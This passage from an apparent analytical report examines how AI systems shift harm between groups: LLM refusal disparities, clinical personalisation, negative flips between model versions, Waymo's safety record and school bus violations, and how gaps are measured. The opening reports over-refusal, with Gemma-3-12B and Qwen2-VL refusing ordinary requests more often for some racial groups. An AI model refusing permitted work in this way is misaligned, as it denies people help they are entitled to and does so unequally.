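*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) examined the effect of the user's identity. Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a request when the user claimed to be a Black man than when he claimed to be white. Haq and Saldías attribute this to safety filters triggered by explicit mentions of race, and report that the effect almost disappeared when the instruction was in African American English instead. But about 98% of the refusals were "soft", such as asking for the full prompt, which could mean that the model misread the task. The instruction in African American English also produced slightly more soft refusals (116) than a standard English one with no stated identity (95), so it didn't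 help users avoid refusals any more than leaving out their identity did. An instruction in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, produced only 16. The other model in the study, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused.

Models differ just as much when shown pictures of people. *VISTA* (2026) reports that Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of questions about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people, while four of the six models tested refused at most 2.2% of questions about any group.

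Most of these audits compare groups at a single point in time, so they show that a safety measure works unevenly but not that it left a group worse off than having no safety measure at all. To show that, researchers would need to test the same model with and without the measure, as the 2021 studies did. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) includes such a test and found the opposite effect. When the safeguards of Llama 3.1 8B were removed, accuracy on questions in African American English fell by about 1%, and the tendency to give simpler explanations to users of the dialect grew stronger. In that model, the safeguards apparently didn't cause the problem and may have reduced it.

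### When information about a group makes predictions worse

Giving a model more information about people can also move errors between groups. Medical prediction models often include attributes such as age group, sex or race, on the assumption that these can only help. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) tested this assumption by comparing "personalised" models, which use group attributes, with "generic" models trained without them.

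In a model that screens for sleep apnoea, adding age group and sex cut the overall error on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%. Two of the six groups did worse:

| Group | Patients | Generic model's error | Personalised model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
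| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |

This can happen because simple models make one adjustment for age and another for sex, then add them together. Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with 101 imaginary patients. All the young men and old women have a disease, and none of the young women or old men do. A generic model that predicts no disease for anyone makes 50 errors. The best simple personalised model raises the predicted risk for being young and again for being female. It is right for young men, old women and old men, but young women get both increases, so it wrongly predicts disease in all 24 of them. Total errors fall from 50 to 24, but all the remaining errors affect young women, for whom the generic model made none.

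Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions for the "fair use" of group attributes. Write *R*(*g*, *h*) for the error rate in group *g* under model *h*. Let *h*₀ be the generic model and *h*[*g*] the personalised model when it receives *g* as the person's group. For every group *g* and every other group *g*′:

- **Rationality:** *R*(*g*, *h*[*g*]) ≤ *R*(*g*, *h*₀). The group does at least as well as it would if the model ignored its attributes.
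- **Envy-freeness:** *R*(*g*, *h*[*g*]) ≤ *R*(*g*, *h*[*g*′]). The group does at least as well as it would by claiming to be a different group.

If either condition fails, members of that group would get more accurate predictions by withholding or misreporting their personal details. When the overall error falls but the first condition fails, personalisation has caused a harm shift, where the harm is prediction errors and the baseline is the generic model.

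A developer checks the first condition by training one additional model without the group attributes and comparing the two models' errors in each group, using data neither model has seen. The developer checks the second by running the personalised model again with each person's group changed. Six groups require 6 comparisons for the first condition and 30 for the second, so some apparent failures will be due to chance unless the developer uses suitable statistical tests.

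Suriyakumar and colleagues ran these checks on six clinical datasets. With a standard method, logistic regression with separate adjustments for each attribute, at least one group did significantly worse in at least four of the datasets. On new patients, this method also slightly raised the overall error in four of the six, so in those four there was no net benefit to weigh against the losses.

An audit of a model that predicts deaths among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury found a clearer harm shift. Including race and sex in the model lowered overall error by 1.4 percentage points. Error fell by 8.1 points for white men and 3.5 points for Black women, but rose by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men in the "other" race category. Error for men in that last group would have been 5.6 points lower if they had reported a different race.

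### Negative flips

A new model may get cases wrong that the old one got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls these cases negative flips. They are easy to count because both models can process the same cases, whereas a patient can't both receive a treatment and go without it.

Negative flips occur even between equally accurate models. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values, with the same design and training data. Both were right on 78.3% of the images, but they differed on 10.4% of them. If the flips were evenly split, replacing one classifier with the other would add errors on about 5.2% of the images and correct the same number.

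If these flips are spread at random, they move errors between individuals but not between groups. The earlier screening example shows what happens when they are concentrated. The table compares the old model, which used the low cutoff, with the new one, which uses the middle cutoff. The numbers in brackets are for the larger and smaller groups.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
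| **Old model right** | 878 (801 + 77) | 22 (9 + 13) |
| **Old model wrong** | 48 (45 + 3) | 52 (45 + 7) |

The new model corrects 48 errors and adds 22. The smaller group makes up a tenth of the patients but has 13 of the 22 new errors. Its negative flip rate is 13%, compared with 1% in the larger group.

Raising the cutoff can only remove flags, so all 48 corrections are avoided false alarms and all 22 new errors are missed illnesses. If missing an illness is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm, the change increased total harm even though it reduced the number of errors.

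Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, especially on cases the old one got right. In an image-classification test by Yan and colleagues, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while overall error rose from 30.29% to 30.47%. Combining many models into an ensemble cut the rate to 1.70% and overall error to 25.98%, but required 187 million parameters instead of 12 million. Simply giving more weight to the cases the old model got right reduced flips slightly in this test but increased them from 7.77% to 11.07% in another.

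A low overall rate of new errors does not guarantee that every group is protected. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) describes an image classifier updated with data in which some cars and trucks were mislabelled. Penalising new errors improved the updated model overall, but its accuracy on cars and trucks often stayed below its overall accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (2021) therefore proposes requiring updates to limit new errors in every group. Researchers are still working on reducing new errors in general, and *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) tackles those that occur when a classifier learns additional categories.

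### What the remedies cost

When bad labels cause the problem, correcting them can help one group without harming another. Xu and colleagues suggest better labelling procedures and warn that these can cost more, but don't estimate how much more. Relabelling won't help if the training data has too few examples from a group.

Including a few dialect examples in the training data may be enough to greatly reduce a filter's errors in the worst group. Kim and colleagues trained a filter only on standard English and found an average accuracy of 95.0% across dialects and types of prompt, but only 68.2% in the worst group. When 1% of the training prompts were in other dialects (about 40 of roughly 4,150, with the total unchanged), accuracy in the worst group rose to 99.5%. Real filters will probably need more dialect prompts, because the harmful and harmless prompts in this study came from two different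 collections, which may have made them unusually easy to tell apart.

A developer who can't get more data can train for the worst-off group. Average-error training minimizes Σ *w* × *R*, where *w* is each group's share of the data and *R* is its error rate. Worst-group training instead minimizes the highest group error rate. GroupDRO, a common method, does this by repeatedly giving more weight to the groups that currently have the most error.

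In the screening example, worst-group training would select the low cutoff, which has an error rate of 10% in both groups. Compared with the middle cutoff, the smaller group would have 10 fewer errors and the larger group 36 more. Because the smaller group gains, this is not what critics call levelling down, where one group is made worse off without helping another.

The cost can be zero if the model is able to fit every group. Kim and colleagues tested GroupDRO with only 0.5% of the training prompts in other dialects:

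| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 97.7% | 84.6% |
| Average error, with equal numbers from each group in every batch | 98.7% | 90.8% |
| Worst-group training (GroupDRO) | 98.7% | 91.5% |

Most of the improvement came from showing the model equal numbers of examples from each group, which GroupDRO also does. The extra gain from focusing on the worst group was tiny compared with the standard deviation across training runs, which was about 17 points.

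Separate models can avoid the compromise. In the screening example, using the high cutoff for the larger group and the low one for the smaller would produce 55 errors, fewer than any shared cutoff. But the hospital would have to know which group each patient belonged to, and each model would have less training data.

Separate models lowered overall error in five of Suriyakumar and colleagues' six clinical datasets, by as much as 7.0 percentage points. In one of those five, where the groups were defined by age and HIV status, overall error fell by 0.4 points while one group's error rose by 23.3 points. Small groups are especially at risk because the number of people needed to guarantee that a gain will carry over to new patients roughly quadruples each time the gain halves.

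A developer can limit this risk by keeping several models and using whichever works best for each group. In the kidney-injury audit, two groups of men did worse with the personalised model. Returning them to the generic model would have removed their losses without affecting anyone else. Separate models cut the error for Black men by 15.6 points compared with the generic model.

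## Which groups and outcomes to count in driverless car safety

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes much fuller mileage figures than its competitors, so researchers can compare its crash rates with those of human drivers. Waymo's rates are much lower for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as well as for people in cars. But its cars also repeatedly drove past stopped school buses while children were getting on or off, and this did not show up in the crash figures.

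### Waymo's crash figures

In June, Waymo (2026) reported on more than 220 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver up to the end of March. Waymo has since extended the figures to 271 million miles. The counts in the table cover the longer period, and those in the first two rows are calculated from the published rates.

| Type of crash | Reduction to March 2026 | Reduction to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
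|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury to anyone | 94% | 95% | 58 | 3 |
| Any injury to anyone | 82% | 82% | 1,023 | 182 |
| Pedestrian crash with injuries | 93% | 93% | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclist crash with injuries | 84% | 86% | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle crash with injuries | 84% | 82% | 43 | 8 |

Safety improved for all three vulnerable groups, and it improved more for pedestrians than for road users as a whole. This is the opposite of the hypothetical case described earlier, in which automation halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. But Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths.

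Waymo produced these figures itself. Outsiders can't independently check the mileage, but they can check the crash counts, because Waymo has to report crashes to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and publishes a list of the ones it used.

Waymo uses police records from the counties where it operates to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had. It divides the number of crashed passenger vehicles by the miles such vehicles drove there, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Finally, Waymo raises the human count of injury crashes because NHTSA estimates that people never report 32% of them to the police.

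That last step raises the human crash rate. Without it, the human rate for all injury crashes would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. The reduction for pedestrians would be 89% instead of 93%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, so the human rate for those is probably slightly too low.

### Choosing the exposure measure

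Waymo counts crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. If two ordinary cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed cars, or one per 100 miles. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and then hits an ordinary car also has a rate of one per 100 miles. Comparing that rate with one crash per 200 miles would make the robotaxi seem twice as dangerous as the ordinary cars, when its record is the same. The average US crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so this mistake would nearly double the robotaxi's apparent risk relative to human drivers.

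A pedestrian's risk depends on both the crash rate per mile and how many miles cars drive nearby, which robotaxis may increase. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its service led to more crashes, but that threshold doesn't follow from its figures. If its injury crash rate is 82% lower than that of human drivers, about 5.6 robotaxi miles carry the same risk as one human-driven mile. Driving empty between passengers is therefore unlikely to cancel the safety gain when a robotaxi replaces a private car. But when it replaces a train journey or a walk, it adds driving, and pedestrians bear part of the extra risk.

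Some of the fall in injuries comes from driverless cars having fewer people inside, which doesn't make pedestrians safer. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos in their sample of crashes were empty. Only 19% of the crashes with an empty Waymo caused or may have caused an injury, compared with 45% of those with an occupied one. Empty cars can't explain most of the improvement, though, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which any airbag deployed also fell by 82%.

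### What outside researchers found

A study by Teoh and colleagues, mainly at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a useful check because it used a different method. They read the companies' descriptions of each crash from 2021 to 2024 and kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This removed 78% of the crashes, many of them tiny scrapes. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of the remaining crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer that caused injury.

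The study couldn't confirm the gains for vulnerable road users, because it had so few cases. A rate ratio below 1 means that Waymo did better than human drivers:

| Crash involved | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| Motorcyclist | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06 to 2.81 |

These results are compatible with either a large gain or a loss for each group. Waymo's later figures cover more than five times the distance, so they are better evidence on this point, even though they come from the company. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whose comment Waymo published with its June analysis, said the company now drives enough miles for direct comparisons. She also thought the consistency between cities strengthened the conclusions.

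Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. That average is the right baseline for detecting a harm shift, because robotaxis replace driving as it is. Comparing robotaxis with it doesn't show whether they drive as well as a careful person would.

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, raises a more basic objection in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. He argues that most of Waymo's miles were driven by older versions of its software and may be weak evidence of how safe the current one is. Teoh and colleagues see the steady results over the years as a sign that Waymo has maintained its level of safety. Both can be right, since a stable average can hide a new fault in a rare situation.

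### The school bus violations

In the US, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report, and its file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), listed no crashes or injuries. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

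The Atlanta case led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its bus cameras. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the violations went back to the first week of classes in August. Bus drivers had not reported any of them.

Waymo updated its software by 17 November and said that its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations. The district then reported five more incidents in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district also asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo refused. In December Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles, which meant updating their software. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless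 vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

In the recall notice, Waymo said that a car that had stopped for a bus might classify itself as blocking the way and move off. Koopman replied that in many of the videos the car never visibly stopped.

One incident had a different cause, according to preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop. Nobody was hurt.

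In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had fully installed the fix. The article puts the total at 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta. (Counts for Austin vary between sources, from 19 to 25.)

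Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). A later change may have solved the problem, but schools were closed for part of that time, and police can't issue a citation unless someone has recorded the violation.

### Why the crash figures missed it

Illegally passing a bus affects an injury crash rate only if the car hits someone. Even then, one crash would barely change the result. If a Waymo had injured a child at a bus stop, Waymo's pedestrian injury crashes would have risen from seven to eight, and the reduction would have fallen from 93% to 91%. The published categories also don't separate children from other pedestrians. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, and the pedestrian total doesn't distinguish that crash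 from one involving an adult.

Averaging over several years also hides new faults. The recall covered software released from 20 August 2025 onwards, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. Waymo's cars had already driven 100 million miles by that July, so nearly half of the miles in its June 2026 analysis came before the affected software. If that release introduced the fault, it resembles the negative flips described earlier, where an update fails on cases the old version handled correctly. The fault may instead have existed in older versions, in which case nobody outside the company noticed it for years.

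Austin found so many cases because its buses have cameras. In Atlanta, reports depended on people happening to see a violation, as Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. The difference between Austin's 19 cases and Atlanta's six may therefore be due more to the cameras than to how the cars drove. Koopman also asks why Waymo didn't find the problem, or act on it, before outsiders made it public.

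### Are children worse off?

Human drivers pass stopped buses too. Austin's school district has issued more than 7,000 citations for it, so Waymo's share is well under 1%. But Waymo also has a tiny share of the city's cars. Koopman and School Transportation News' *Intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses* both compare the number of violations per vehicle, with very different results:

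| | School Transportation News | Koopman |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars in Austin | Just over 100 | 200 |
| Waymo violations | 25 | 24 |
| Violations per Waymo car | About 1 in 4 | About 1 in 8 |
| Violations per ordinary car | 1 in 263 | About 1 in 100 |
| Waymo's rate relative to ordinary cars | 65 times | About 12 times |

Koopman calls his own estimate rough and settles on "perhaps 10x worse".

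Neither comparison accounts for how much each car drives. By NHTSA's figures, about 2,000 robotaxis drive two million miles a week, or around 1,000 miles each. If a private car drives 250 miles a week, the ratios fall to about 16 and 3 per mile. They may still be too high, because many cars in greater Austin rarely go near the district's buses.

A fair comparison requires knowing how often vehicles fail to stop when they encounter a bus with its stop arm out. The bus cameras record only violations, so they don't show how many encounters there were. Suppose human drivers fail to stop in 1% of encounters. Waymo's rate would be two and a half times the human rate if its 25 violations came from 1,000 encounters, but half the human rate if they came from 5,000.

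Waymo could supply its side of the comparison with human drivers. In a January statement quoted by Education Week (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the US, that none of the incidents involved a collision, and that Waymo is confident it outperforms human drivers around school buses. The statement included no violation rate for Waymo or human drivers.

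The district also says that about 98% of the drivers it cited in the first semester did not get a second citation. Koopman takes this as a sign that people learn from a fine, whereas Waymo's cars kept repeating the mistake. This is weak evidence of learning, because if only about one ordinary car in 100 gets a citation in a semester, nearly all drivers would avoid a second one even if fines had no effect. The contrast does point to a real difference, though, because a software fault can affect every car that runs the same version, unlike one driver's bad habit.

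A count of violations doesn't measure injuries. A robotaxi that slowly passes a stopped school bus while tracking every child may be less dangerous than a distracted driver who passes it at 35 mph. But NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* quotes a letter from the school district about a Waymo that passed a bus while a student was still in the road.

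The answer also depends on whether the group is all children or only children at bus stops. Suppose 90% of the risk cars pose to a group of children comes from ordinary streets and 10% from bus stops. If robotaxis cut the risk on ordinary streets by 90%, the children's total risk would rise only if the risk at bus stops became more than nine times as high. With a smaller increase, the children would be safer overall but in more danger each time they caught the bus.

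The record shows a hazard to children, and the rough figures suggest that Waymo's cars may have broken this law more often per mile than human drivers, but this doesn't establish a harm shift. Koopman would instead require a robotaxi to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation. A reader of his newsletter objected that cars less safe in rare cases could still prevent many deaths overall. Whether that would justify the added risk is a moral question.

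### How driving software distributes risk

Software also affects who bears risk whenever it chooses a speed, a gap or a position in the lane. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* discusses a patent for a car travelling between a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The automated car moves away from the truck and closer to the small car to minimise total harm, since hitting the small car would probably be less severe. If this prevents four crashes with trucks and causes three with small cars, total harm falls, but people in small cars are worse off. Smaller, cheaper cars could also be hit more often if automated cars keep a longer distance behind vehicles that do more damage in a collision. The owners of these smaller cars may be poorer.

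Waymo's crash categories couldn't reveal such a shift. Its figures for side-to-side collisions between vehicles show an 82% fall in injury crashes, but they combine trucks with small cars. People in small cars could be much safer than they were among human drivers, but less safe than if the software kept to the middle of the lane. Whether this is an unequal gain or a harm shift depends on the baseline, as in the earlier examples.

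*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when software takes account of other people's risk. Tolksdorf and colleagues define risk as the expected severity of a collision and calculate it separately for the automated car and for each other road user. These risks can differ because a crash with a car hurts a cyclist far more than the people inside the car, or because one driver sees clearly while the other has a blind spot.

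The researchers compared three kinds of planning, each of which also tries to keep the car moving along its route:

- **Self-regarding:** minimises the risk to the automated car.
- **Altruistic:** minimises the average risk to the other road users.
- **Collective:** minimises the average of those two quantities.

The simulations covered 683 scenarios involving junctions, merging traffic and highways. In one, the automated car had to turn left across traffic. The self-regarding version turned before another car reached the junction, while the collective and altruistic versions waited for that car to pass. Across all scenarios, collective planning lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with self-regarding planning, and raised the automated car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. Altruistic planning had the highest total risk because it put the automated car in much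 more danger without consistently protecting others much better than collective planning did.

Switching from self-regarding to collective planning therefore shifts a small amount of harm onto the people in the automated car. The case for collective planning is stronger when a robotaxi is empty, because nobody is inside to bear that extra risk.

These results depend on strong simplifications. The simulated road users didn't react to the automated car, and the researchers chose how well each could predict its movements. Collective planning also uses an average, so it could still raise the risk to one person if that lowered the risk to others by more, as in the example of the truck and the small car.

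### Detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians

Software can better protect people it detects reliably, and research has found that camera-based detection is less reliable for some groups. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) found that standard models were less accurate at detecting pedestrians with darker skin. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that they missed children considerably more often than adults.

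Both studies tested research models on camera images. Waymo's cars also use lidar and radar, which depend much less on skin colour, so they may not have the same detection gaps. A child is still a smaller target for any sensor. Waymo's cars had only seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271 million miles, too few for a breakdown by age or skin colour to reveal much. Testing how early the complete system detects different pedestrians, by day and at night, could reveal a gap before it causes injuries.

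## Measuring the gap between groups

Analysts usually compare two groups' risks using the risk difference, which is one group's risk minus the other's, or the risk ratio, which is one group's risk divided by the other's. In the two-group example, the smaller group's rate starts at 2.0 per 1,000 and the larger group's at 1.0, so the difference is 1.0 per 1,000 and the ratio is 2. With the AI system, the rates are 3.0 and 0.6, so the difference grows to 2.4 per 1,000 and the ratio to 5.

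A difference in rates is easy to convert into a number of people. With the system, the smaller group suffers 240 more harms a year than it would at the larger group's rate. Converting a ratio of 5 takes more information, because it could mean rates of 5 per million and 1 per million, or 50% and 10%.

Each measure also misses some kinds of harm. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* points out that the ratio would stay the same if everyone's risk doubled. The difference would stay the same if everyone's risk rose by the same amount.

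### When the two measures disagree

Suppose a system cuts the larger group's harm rate from 1.0 to 0.4 per 1,000 and the smaller group's from 2.0 to 1.2. Both groups are safer, and the difference between their rates falls from 1.0 to 0.8. But the ratio of the smaller group's rate to the larger group's rises from 2 to 3, because the larger group's risk fell by 60% and the smaller group's by only 40%.

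In *Measuring health disparities*, Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015) worked out when the difference and the ratio move in opposite directions. If both groups' risks fall, the difference narrows when the higher-risk group's risk falls by more in absolute terms, but the ratio narrows only when that group's risk falls by more in percentage terms. In this case, the larger group's rate fell by 0.6, so the smaller group's rate had to fall by more than 0.6 to narrow the difference and by more than 1.2 to lower the ratio. A fall between 0.6 and 1.2 narrows the difference but raises the ratio, and this range is wider when the starting ratio is higher.

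Between 1950 and 1988, the difference between Black and white infant mortality rates in the US fell from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births, while the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rose from 1.64 to 2.07. Someone could accurately report that the gap had nearly halved or that it had grown, depending on which measure they used.

The ratio between two groups' rates of an outcome often rises as the outcome becomes rarer. Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, illustrates this with a test that 20% of an advantaged group and 37% of a disadvantaged group fail. When the pass mark is lowered so that only 5% and 13% fail, the ratio of failure rates rises from 1.85 to 2.60, although nobody's ability has changed. The lower mark is further out in the tail of the advantaged group's scores, where scores thin out faster, so lowering it removes 75% of that group's failures and 65%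 of the disadvantaged group's. *Disparities in Socio-Economic Outcomes* (2012) gives a mathematical condition under which this pattern always holds.

Mackenbach, Martikainen and colleagues (2016), in *The arithmetic of reducing relative and absolute inequalities in health*, studied deaths in five European countries from 1970 to 2010. Most often, death rates fell by a larger percentage in higher social classes, which necessarily raises the ratio of lower-class to higher-class death rates. In about half of those cases, the absolute difference between the rates still fell.

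A harm becoming rarer doesn't explain every rise in the ratio between groups' rates. Scanlan proposes measuring how far apart two bell curves of underlying risk would have to be, in standard deviations, to produce the observed rates. Lowering the pass mark leaves this distance at about 0.5. If the system above had moved everyone's risk along such a curve by the same amount, the smaller group's rate would have fallen to about 0.84 and the ratio would have risen only to 2.1. The actual ratio of 3 therefore suggests that the smaller group benefited less from the system. This check assumes that risk follows a bell curve, which is hard to verify for rare harms.

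### Which measure to report

Public health researchers disagree about whether to judge success by the ratio between groups or the difference. Mackenbach (2020), in *Re-thinking health inequalities*, argues for the difference. He writes that no European country had reduced relative inequalities in recent decades, whereas some had reduced absolute ones by getting effective treatment to poorer people. He therefore calls making the ratio the target "a recipe for frustration".

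Leyland (2020), in *What should we think about widening relative inequalities in health?*, replies that if a country can cut deaths by some percentage among advantaged people, it has failed unless it cuts them by at least the same percentage among disadvantaged people. He accepts a smaller difference between the groups as a partial success but wants to keep a lower ratio as the goal.

The difference in risk between groups is more useful than the ratio for judging a harm shift because it can be compared directly with the harm prevented elsewhere. The ratio can also change sharply when the lower-risk group has very few harms, as *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality* notes. If a company's passengers suffered one injury last year and two this year, the ratio of pedestrian to passenger risk could halve even if pedestrian risk stayed the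 same. Leyland has a point about what a health service ought to be able to achieve, but his argument concerns unequal gains rather than shifted harm.

Reviews usually recommend reporting both absolute and relative measures of a gap, but many studies give only ratios, according to *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*. The World Health Organization recommends that analysts summarising a gap report both measures, along with the overall rate and each group's share of the population, and flag results based on small samples (Bergen, Kirkby and colleagues, 2025, *Writing about health inequality*).

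### Why a gap can't identify a harm shift

In the first two cases below, the ratio rises from 2 to 5, but only the first is a harm shift. In the third, the gap disappears and total harm falls, but risk rises for 900,000 people.

| Case | Larger group, per 1,000 | Smaller group, per 1,000 | Difference | Ratio | Harms a year | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-group example | 1.0 → 0.6 | 2.0 → 3.0 | 1.0 → 2.4 | 2 → 5 | 1,100 → 840 | Smaller group |
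| Both groups gain | 1.0 → 0.3 | 2.0 → 1.5 | 1.0 → 1.2 | 2 → 5 | 1,100 → 420 | Nobody |
| The gap closes | 1.0 → 1.05 | 2.0 → 1.05 | 1.0 → 0 | 2 → 1 | 1,100 → 1,050 | Larger group |

In Moonesinghe and Beckles' figures, infant mortality fell slightly for both Black and white Americans from 2003 to 2004, yet the gap between them widened on both measures. From 2004 to 2005, mortality rose from 13.60 to 13.63 per 1,000 for Black infants and from 5.66 to 5.76 for white infants, and the gap narrowed on both measures. These changes are tiny and may be due to chance, but someone tracking only the gap would have recorded the first change as bad and the second as good.

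A company that publishes only a ratio leaves out what would settle the question, which is each group's risk with and without the system.

### The four-fifths rule and error rates

Auditors of AI systems often compare decisions instead of harms. A well-known test is the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rough check on hiring procedures. If a group's selection rate is below 80% of the most-selected group's rate, the agencies generally treat that as evidence that the procedure disadvantages that group.

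In Scanlan's example, the original pass rates are 63% and 80%. The first is 79% of the second, so the test narrowly fails the rule. Lowering the pass mark raises the rates to 87% and 95%, and the test comfortably meets the rule at 92%. But the disparity in failure rates grows, with their ratio rising from 1.85 to 2.60.

The rule was designed for allocating benefits such as jobs, and is almost useless for rare harms. In the two-group example, 99.70% of the smaller group and 99.94% of the larger group are unharmed in a year. The first figure is 99.8% of the second, so the system passes even though it causes 100 extra harms in the smaller group.

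Nor can the rule detect whether decisions are correct. Suppose a child protection office receives reports about 1,000 children in a town and 1,000 in the countryside, and investigates 200 in each place. The selection rates are identical, but more of the rural children need help:

| | Town | Countryside |
|---|---|---|
| Children who need help | 200 | 400 |
| Investigated and need help | 160 | 180 |
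| Investigated but don't need help | 40 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 5% (40 of 800) | 3.3% (20 of 600) |
| False negative rate | 20% (40 of 200) | 55% (220 of 400) |

The false positive rate is the share of children not needing help who are investigated anyway. If one group has a higher rate, it bears more needless intrusion. The false negative rate is the share of children needing help who are not investigated, so a group with a higher rate is more often left in danger. In this example, town families face more needless intrusion, and rural children are left in danger far more often.

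Calculating either rate requires knowing which children needed help, including those the office never visited. The rates also don't measure how often people face a decision. If neighbours and teachers report one group twice as often as another, its members will undergo twice as many needless investigations even when the false positive rates are equal.

### When scores don't predict selections

Most fairness measures assess only the AI system itself. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for judging AI systems against ethical principles. Of the 367 that concerned fairness, 87.5% assessed the model or its output. Many of the measures had little connection to where people experience harm.

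*Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) tested whether such measures predict who gets selected. Ten language models scored candidates for four jobs. Each pool contained eight candidates, one for every combination of two sexes and four racial groups, with names indicating the group. The researchers simulated an employer who picks the highest-scoring candidates, and compared each group's selection rate with that of white men.

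When the models scored résumés, the gap between groups' average scores, a common measure of bias, had a correlation of only 0.13 with the gap in selection rates. The correlation was 0.89 in a second task, where the models graded essays by native and non-native English speakers. Cyberey and colleagues think the correlations differed because of how the scores were distributed. The essay scores were fairly evenly spread, but the résumé scores were bunched at the high end with a few extreme outliers.

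When scores are bunched, a tiny difference can decide who is selected. If a model gives every man 0.99 and every woman 0.98, the average gap is only 0.01, but men get all the jobs. One outlier can also move a group's average a long way without affecting who comes top. In the résumé task, the usual measures often ranked models with larger selection gaps as fairer, so auditors who relied on them could have chosen the wrong model.

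Cyberey and colleagues recommend a rank-based measure called the rank-biserial correlation. Across all possible pairs with one candidate from each group, it is the share in which the first group's candidate scores higher minus the share in which the second group's does. In the example with scores of 0.99 and 0.98, it would be 1, its maximum. Its correlation with selection gaps was 0.86 for résumés and 0.94 for essays. These high correlations are unsurprising because the simulated employer selected people by rank, whereas a real recruiter might overrule the model. Still, the experiment is good evidence for auditing the decisions that people will make with a model's scores.

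### A randomised trial in child protection

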